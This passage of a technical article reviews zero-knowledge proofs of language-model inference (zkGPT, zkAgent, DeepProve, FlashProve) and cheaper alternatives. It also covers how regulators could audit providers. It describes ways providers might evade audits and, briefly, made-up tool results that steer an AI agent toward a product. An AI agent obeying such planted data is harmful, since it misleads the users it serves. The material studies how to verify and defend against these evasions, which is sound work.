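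These reasons are plausible, but the factor of 30 is misleading. The 312 teraflops are the peak speed of the A100's tensor cores, which multiply matrices of 16-bit floating-point numbers. Generating a proof mostly involves multiplying 254-bit integers modulo a prime. On a GPU that works with 32-bit pieces, each integer is split into eight, so schoolbook multiplication takes 64 small products before the reduction modulo *p*. The A100's general-purpose cores do this work, and their peak speed is 19.5 teraflops in single precision. With this figure in place of 312, zkGPT's advantage in computing power per proof shrinks from about 22-fold to 1.4-fold. The new figure is also a rough estimate, because peak floating-point speed is a poor predictor of the speed of modular integer arithmetic.

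The choice of model may also have put zkLLM at a disadvantage. GPT-2 is tiny compared with the 13-billion-parameter models that zkLLM can handle, and processing one small block at a time may not keep a GPU busy. The GPU might have shown a bigger advantage on a larger model. Only a run of both systems on the same machine could settle this, and Qu and colleagues don't report one. They did find that a 16-core CPU can come close to a data-centre GPU on a small model, which matters to a prover without one.

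### Faster systems since zkGPT

Later systems report their speed in tokens per second or per minute. zkGPT's speed in these units depends on which tokens are counted. Each proof covers one forward pass, which processes the 32 tokens of the test input and produces one output token. zkGPT's speed is therefore 2.8 tokens a minute if only output tokens count, and 88 if all 32 input tokens count.

The difference matters because a proof can cover a finished text in one pass. No token in GPT-2 attends to later ones, so running the model once on the complete text gives the same result at each position as generating the text token by token. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to prove a whole transcript at once. It also covers steps outside the transformer blocks and, for AI agents, the results of calls to external tools. Its quantization scheme depends only on the weights,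 not the input, so that the single pass matches the original run.

For GPT-2 and a transcript of 512 tokens, zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total. Wang and colleagues put the speedup over zkGPT at 767 times. This implies that zkGPT takes about 307 seconds per token, which is 14 times the published 21.8 seconds per proof and adds up to 44 hours for the transcript. Longer inputs probably explain much of the gap. If zkGPT made a separate proof for each token, the average input would have about 256 tokens instead of 32. If every proof took the published 21.8 seconds, the speedup would be about 55 times, but this is an underestimate because longer inputs take more time.

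Most of the 767-fold speedup comes from proving the transcript in a single pass. Separate proofs for inputs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 512 tokens would process 131,328 positions, compared with 512 in one pass. If proving time grows in proportion to input length, this accounts for a factor of 256 and leaves a factor of 3 for everything else. The comparison also assumes a separate zkGPT proof for every token in the transcript. In practice, some of those tokens come from the user or from tools, not the model. If the model had written only 50 of the 512 tokens, zkGPT would need 50 proofs, and at 307 seconds each the speedup would be 75.

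*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), published at the security conference CCS, also proves the finished output instead of rebuilding the generation process step by step in a circuit. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and about 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent Google model. When several machines share the work, the rate rises to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

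Gailly and colleagues report a speedup of 20 to 60 times over the state of the art. The project's code page, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, lists zkGPT at about 0.05 tokens per second, counting one token per 21.8-second proof and not adjusting for longer inputs. It gives DeepProve's speed on a 24-core CPU as 67 GPT-2 tokens a minute, which is 24 times zkGPT's rate. The 174 tokens a minute are 63 times zkGPT's rate, but only twice as fast if all 32 positions in zkGPT's input count as tokens. Counting one token per proof is a little unfair to zkGPT, since one forward pass can serve for many tokens, but counting all 32 would imply that zkGPT checks a generated text, which it doesn't do.

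Both systems worked with small models. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced proofs for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, at 53 to 77 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company described these as alpha results. The proofs are 4 to 8 MB in size and take less than a second to check.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype the company developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a "mixture of experts" model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. The prover's work grows with the smaller number. The prover also loads the weights from ordinary memory a layer at a time, so it can run on a single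 H100 with 80 GB.

FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the prover handles 24 requests together in about 221 seconds. That comes to about 24,600 tokens, or 1,024 for each request, so the rate counts every position in the 1,024-token window, the longest context the prototype supports. The window holds the prompt as well as the reply, so a proof for a 900-token prompt covers at most 124 output tokens. For a single request, the rate drops to 17 tokens a second, and the proof takes about a minute.

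Anthropic compared FlashProve with ordinary inference, not with zkGPT. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a proof took about 72 times the GPU time of running the model with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Qu and colleagues give no such ratio for zkGPT, but we can make a rough estimate. A pass over 32 tokens takes about 2.7 billion multiplications and as many additions. Even at 1% of the 10.2 teraflops they claim for their CPU, this would take about 0.05 seconds, and the proof takes about 400 times as long.

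The gap in scale is much larger. zkGPT proves the use of 85 million weights on 32 positions in 21.8 seconds, while FlashProve proves the use of 17 billion weights on 111 positions every second. By the product of weights and positions, FlashProve is about 15,000 times faster, although part of that speedup comes from the GPU. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

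FlashProve makes more work for the verifier. Each proof is about 19 MB, nearly 200 times the size of zkGPT's, and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. The provider also spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, though one commitment covers about 16 million requests. But FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break BN254, the elliptic curve used in zkGPT's commitments, which has about 100 bits of security against ordinary computers.

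The team also proved FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. These proofs cover the protocol and a slow reference verifier, which gave the same result as the fast C++ verifier meant for everyday use on every test proof. The prover's code hasn't been checked in this way. An error there couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

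## What a proof of inference would tell an auditor

Qu and colleagues propose that a regulator use the service anonymously, like any other customer, and then demand proofs for the answers it received. They don't expect providers to prove every answer, but a provider who can't produce a valid proof when the regulator demands one may face a penalty.

### Auditing a sample

Suppose a provider answers 5% of all queries with a cheaper substitute model. A single audit of a random answer misses this with probability 0.95, and 60 independent audits all miss it with probability $0.95^{60}$, or about 0.046. The chance of catching at least one substituted answer is therefore

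$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

Each zkGPT proof takes the provider 21.8 seconds, so 60 proofs take about 22 minutes. The number of audits needed depends on how often the provider cheats, not on how many queries the service answers. Catching a substitution rate *f* with 95% probability takes about 3/*f* audits, so a rate of 1% takes about 300. A provider who cheats on one answer in a million will almost certainly go undetected, even if all those answers go to the same customer.

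Sampling also makes slow provers practical. Even with FlashProve's 94-fold overhead, proving one answer in 10,000 raises the provider's total computing time by less than 1%.

An honest provider can always produce a valid proof, so one failure is stronger evidence of cheating than a bad answer, which could be bad luck. The penalty has to exceed the savings from all the substitutions that nobody audits. If each substitution saves a tenth of a cent and the regulator audits one answer in 100,000, the provider saves an average of $100 for every substitution audited, so cheating remains profitable if the fine is below $100.

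All this assumes the provider can't prepare for the audit. It must publish its commitment before the queries arrive, and the commitment must be the same for everyone. Otherwise it could commit to the small model and give valid proofs for that model's answers. The regulator's queries must also look like everyone else's, or the provider could use the big model only for them. So the regulator must use ordinary accounts and prompts, and ask for a proof only after it gets the answer. The regulator could instead pick from real customers' queries, since the provider couldn't tell in advance which ones would be picked. But zkGPT treats the input as public, so the regulator would see what those customers wrote.

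The provider must also serve the same model that it proves. zkGPT proves a 16-bit integer version of GPT-2, and Qu and colleagues call this reliance on quantization the system's main limitation, because it can't directly prove a floating-point run. A service that answers in floating point and proves in integers is running two slightly different models. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the two models' outputs then diverge. If the regulator tolerates such differences, the provider can serve a cheaper, more coarsely rounded model undetected. According to Razzaq, FlashProve's benchmark also used two number formats, with 4-bit weights in the proofs and 8-bit floating point in the ordinary runs in the speed comparison.

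### From text to text

A customer sends and receives text, but a zkGPT proof starts and ends with embeddings, the lists of 768 numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The verifier supplies the input embeddings, and making them from text requires GPT-2's embedding table. The table has a row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and holds about 39 million numbers, nearly a third of the model's weights. Unless the provider publishes the table, which would reveal that part of the model, the auditor can't tell whether the embeddings match the text.

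GPT-2 uses the same table to choose the next token. It compares the last output embedding with every row, which gives each possible token a score, and then picks one. zkGPT proves the embedding but not the choice, so a provider could let the small model write all the answers. When the regulator demands a proof, the provider could run the big model once over the finished text and produce a valid proof of the resulting embeddings.

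To catch this, the auditor has to check that each token in the answer follows from the embedding before it. This is easy if the service always picks the token with the highest score. Many services instead pick at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. The provider can then claim that the small model's choices were due to chance, unless it and the auditor can fix the random numbers in advance.

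Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial, proof-of-concept implementation for a single token. They are promoting their own rival system, DeepProve, which covers whole replies, but their description fits zkGPT's published protocol and its test on a single 32-token pass.

zkAgent's proof begins with the lookup of tokens in the embedding table and ends with the choice of output tokens. Wang and colleagues also consider a different kind of fraud, in which the provider runs the right model but feeds it false information. A made-up search result, for example, could steer an AI agent towards a particular product. zkAgent therefore requires a further proof for each tool result. Depending on the tool, this proof shows either that the data came from a particular server over an encrypted connection or that a program ran correctly. Proving a real session with a coding assistant took about 100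 seconds.

### How strong the guarantees are

Soundness is the property that protects the auditor. Qu and colleagues prove it by considering the places where a provider could cheat. If only the final output is wrong, the GKR check fails. If a rounding result is wrong and the provider derives the lookup values from it correctly, at least one of those values isn't in the table, so the Lasso check fails. If the provider adjusts the lookup values to fit the table, they no longer match the rounding results, so the GKR check fails.

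In each case, the provider can avoid detection only if the random challenge happens to favor it. With a few million lookups and a 254-bit prime, the chance of this is roughly $2^{-230}$. It needs to be this small because the Fiat–Shamir transformation lets a cheating prover keep trying in private until it gets a hash value that works. If the chance were $2^{-45}$, as in Thaler's interactive implementation from 2013, about 35 trillion attempts would be enough. The soundness proof covers the interactive protocol, so the downloadable version also depends on the assumption that hash values are as good as random challenges.

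The elliptic curve behind the commitments is a weaker point. It has 100 bits of security, so the best known attacks take about $2^{100}$ operations, or 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion per second. A successful attacker could make one commitment fit several sets of weights. Breaking the curve later wouldn't cast doubt on proofs that an auditor had already checked, because the provider would have needed the attack when it made them.

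Zero knowledge protects the provider, and the auditor learns just as much from a proof without it. The protocol in the zkGPT paper doesn't mask the sumcheck messages, and the timing breakdown has no entry for masking, so the 21.8-second proving time is probably for a version that isn't zero-knowledge yet. Even without zero knowledge, a small number of audits could leak only part of the model. Each proof is 101 KB, so 60 proofs can reveal at most about 6 MB of the roughly 170 MB of weights.

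The output embeddings are part of the public statement, so masks wouldn't hide them. An ordinary customer sees only the chosen tokens, but the auditor also gets an embedding of 768 numbers for each token. Those numbers would help anyone trying to train a copy of the model.

The guarantees also depend on a verifier program that follows the protocol correctly, and even the written protocol contains a slip. In the last step, the verifier combines the values of four blocks of data at a random point: the input *X*, the weights *W*, the rounding results *A* and the lookup values *L*. Two extra coordinates, *a* and *b*, distinguish the blocks, so the combined value should be

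$$X(1-a)(1-b) + W(1-a)b + A\,a(1-b) + L\,ab.$$

The paper gives (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) as the factor for *L* as well. A verifier that used this formula would reject honest proofs. This is probably a misprint, but a similar mistake in a verifier's code could make it accept false proofs.

FlashProve's developers tried to rule out such mistakes with machine-checked proofs in Lean. They had a particular reason to do so because, as Constantin reports, Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and its choices can be hard to audit. But Lean can't guarantee that the soundness theorem describes the system people run. People still have to check this by hand, and according to Pogorelec, the code comes with an interactive visualizer to help them.

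The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written Lean code can be valuable evidence, but only after some tests. The same applies to FlashProve's Lean code if Claude wrote part of it.

### Identity and quality

Even a flawless proof only tells an auditor which model produced the output. The zkGPT prover shows that the committed weights are 16-bit integers and that running the public architecture with them produces the output. The weights could still be random numbers or belong to a dangerous model.

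The committed weights could even be those of a smaller model. Each block in GPT-2 adds its results to its input, so a block whose output matrices and biases are all zero changes nothing. A provider could commit to 12 blocks, six of which do nothing, run only the other six, and pass every audit.

An evaluator can close this gap by testing the committed model. Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators can't currently confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. With proofs of inference, an evaluator could send its test questions to the service, check the proofs against the public commitment, and publish the commitment alongside the test results. A customer who later received a proof could compare its commitment with the one the evaluator published. If they matched, the answer came from the weights the evaluator had tested.

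To check an average score, the evaluator could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. A test for rare, dangerous behaviour needs proofs of more answers, because a provider might pass it by replacing only a few. Proving 1,000 single-pass answers with zkGPT would take about six hours.

The test may miss a flaw in the weights if none of its questions reveal it. Every update requires a new commitment and a new evaluation. A provider can also change a model's behaviour without altering the weights, by putting hidden instructions before the customer's text. In zkGPT, these instructions would be part of the public input, so the auditor would see them.

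Anthropic expects several groups besides evaluators to use FlashProve. Constantin reports that one is customers of routing services, which pass queries to other companies' models. These customers could check that they got the model they paid for, not a cheaper one or one trained to imitate it. Razzaq adds that AI companies could detect tampering with their own servers, and that users could verify where a text came from. Developers therefore have their own reasons to adopt the technique. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organization FAR.AI, makes this point about insider threats.

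A valid proof shows only that a particular inference took place, and the same chips could have done other work. Regulators could use such proofs to check that a provider serves only approved models, or that its chips are running models and not training new ones, but they would also need to know how much the chips can compute and account for all of it. Anthropic suggests that these checks could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

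### Cheaper checks

An auditor that has the weights can check answers without a cryptographic proof by rerunning the model on a sample of queries and comparing the results. One pass over a finished answer can check every token. This takes about as much computation as ordinary inference, but the auditor needs suitable hardware. In FlashProve's speed comparison, ordinary inference with Llama 4 Maverick ran on eight H100 GPUs, whereas a CPU can check the proof. The provider also has to trust the auditor with its weights, which are a trade secret. Even if the provider is honest, the results may not match exactly, because floating-point results vary slightly between chips and with the number of requests processed together.

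TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect introduced in 2025, allows for these small variations. While the model runs, the provider records a fingerprint made up of the largest activations (the model's intermediate values) in the last hidden layer and their positions. The auditor runs the model over the same text and checks whether its own values are close enough. Fingerprints are small and take the provider very little computation, but the auditor still needs the weights. They also don't prove which model chose the tokens. The provider could generate the text with a small model, then run the large one over it once to produce a valid fingerprint, although it would have to do this for every answer if it had to send a fingerprint with each one.

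*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only part of the computation. The provider commits to all intermediate values with a Merkle tree, a tree of hash values whose root fixes every entry. The verifier picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals the entries along them. This method takes milliseconds instead of the minutes needed for a full proof, but its proofs are somewhat larger.

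The tradeoff is weaker soundness, because a provider who falsified only a few values would usually escape detection. The method therefore relies on the statistical property that models with different behavior also have clearly different intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this for an image classifier, ResNet-18, and for the language model Llama-2-7B. They also tried several ways of faking the values, including reconstructing them by gradient descent, and the checks caught them all, though a cleverer attack might still work.

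Weaker soundness may be acceptable for repeated audits. If each check caught a substituted answer only half the time, the regulator in the earlier example would need about 120 audits instead of 60, but each would require far less computation. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two competing servers. If the servers disagree about an answer and one of them is honest, the verifier can find out which is right in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length.

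Some services may already use cryptography to hide customers' text from the provider. They can split the computation among several parties, none of which sees the whole text, or compute directly on encrypted data. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes using this protection to verify the answers as well. The verification adds little computation only for a service that wants the privacy anyway, because both techniques require much more computation than running the model on plain text.

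Attested hardware avoids most of the extra computation that a proof requires. Modern CPUs and some AI chips can measure the software they load and sign the result with a built-in key, so a remote auditor can check that nobody has tampered with the code. If the measured software also checks the weights against a published hash, the signature ties the answer to a particular model. The model runs at close to its normal speed, and the weights stay secret. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the key. Researchers have extracted such keys from several generations of processors, and anyone who has one can sign false reports.
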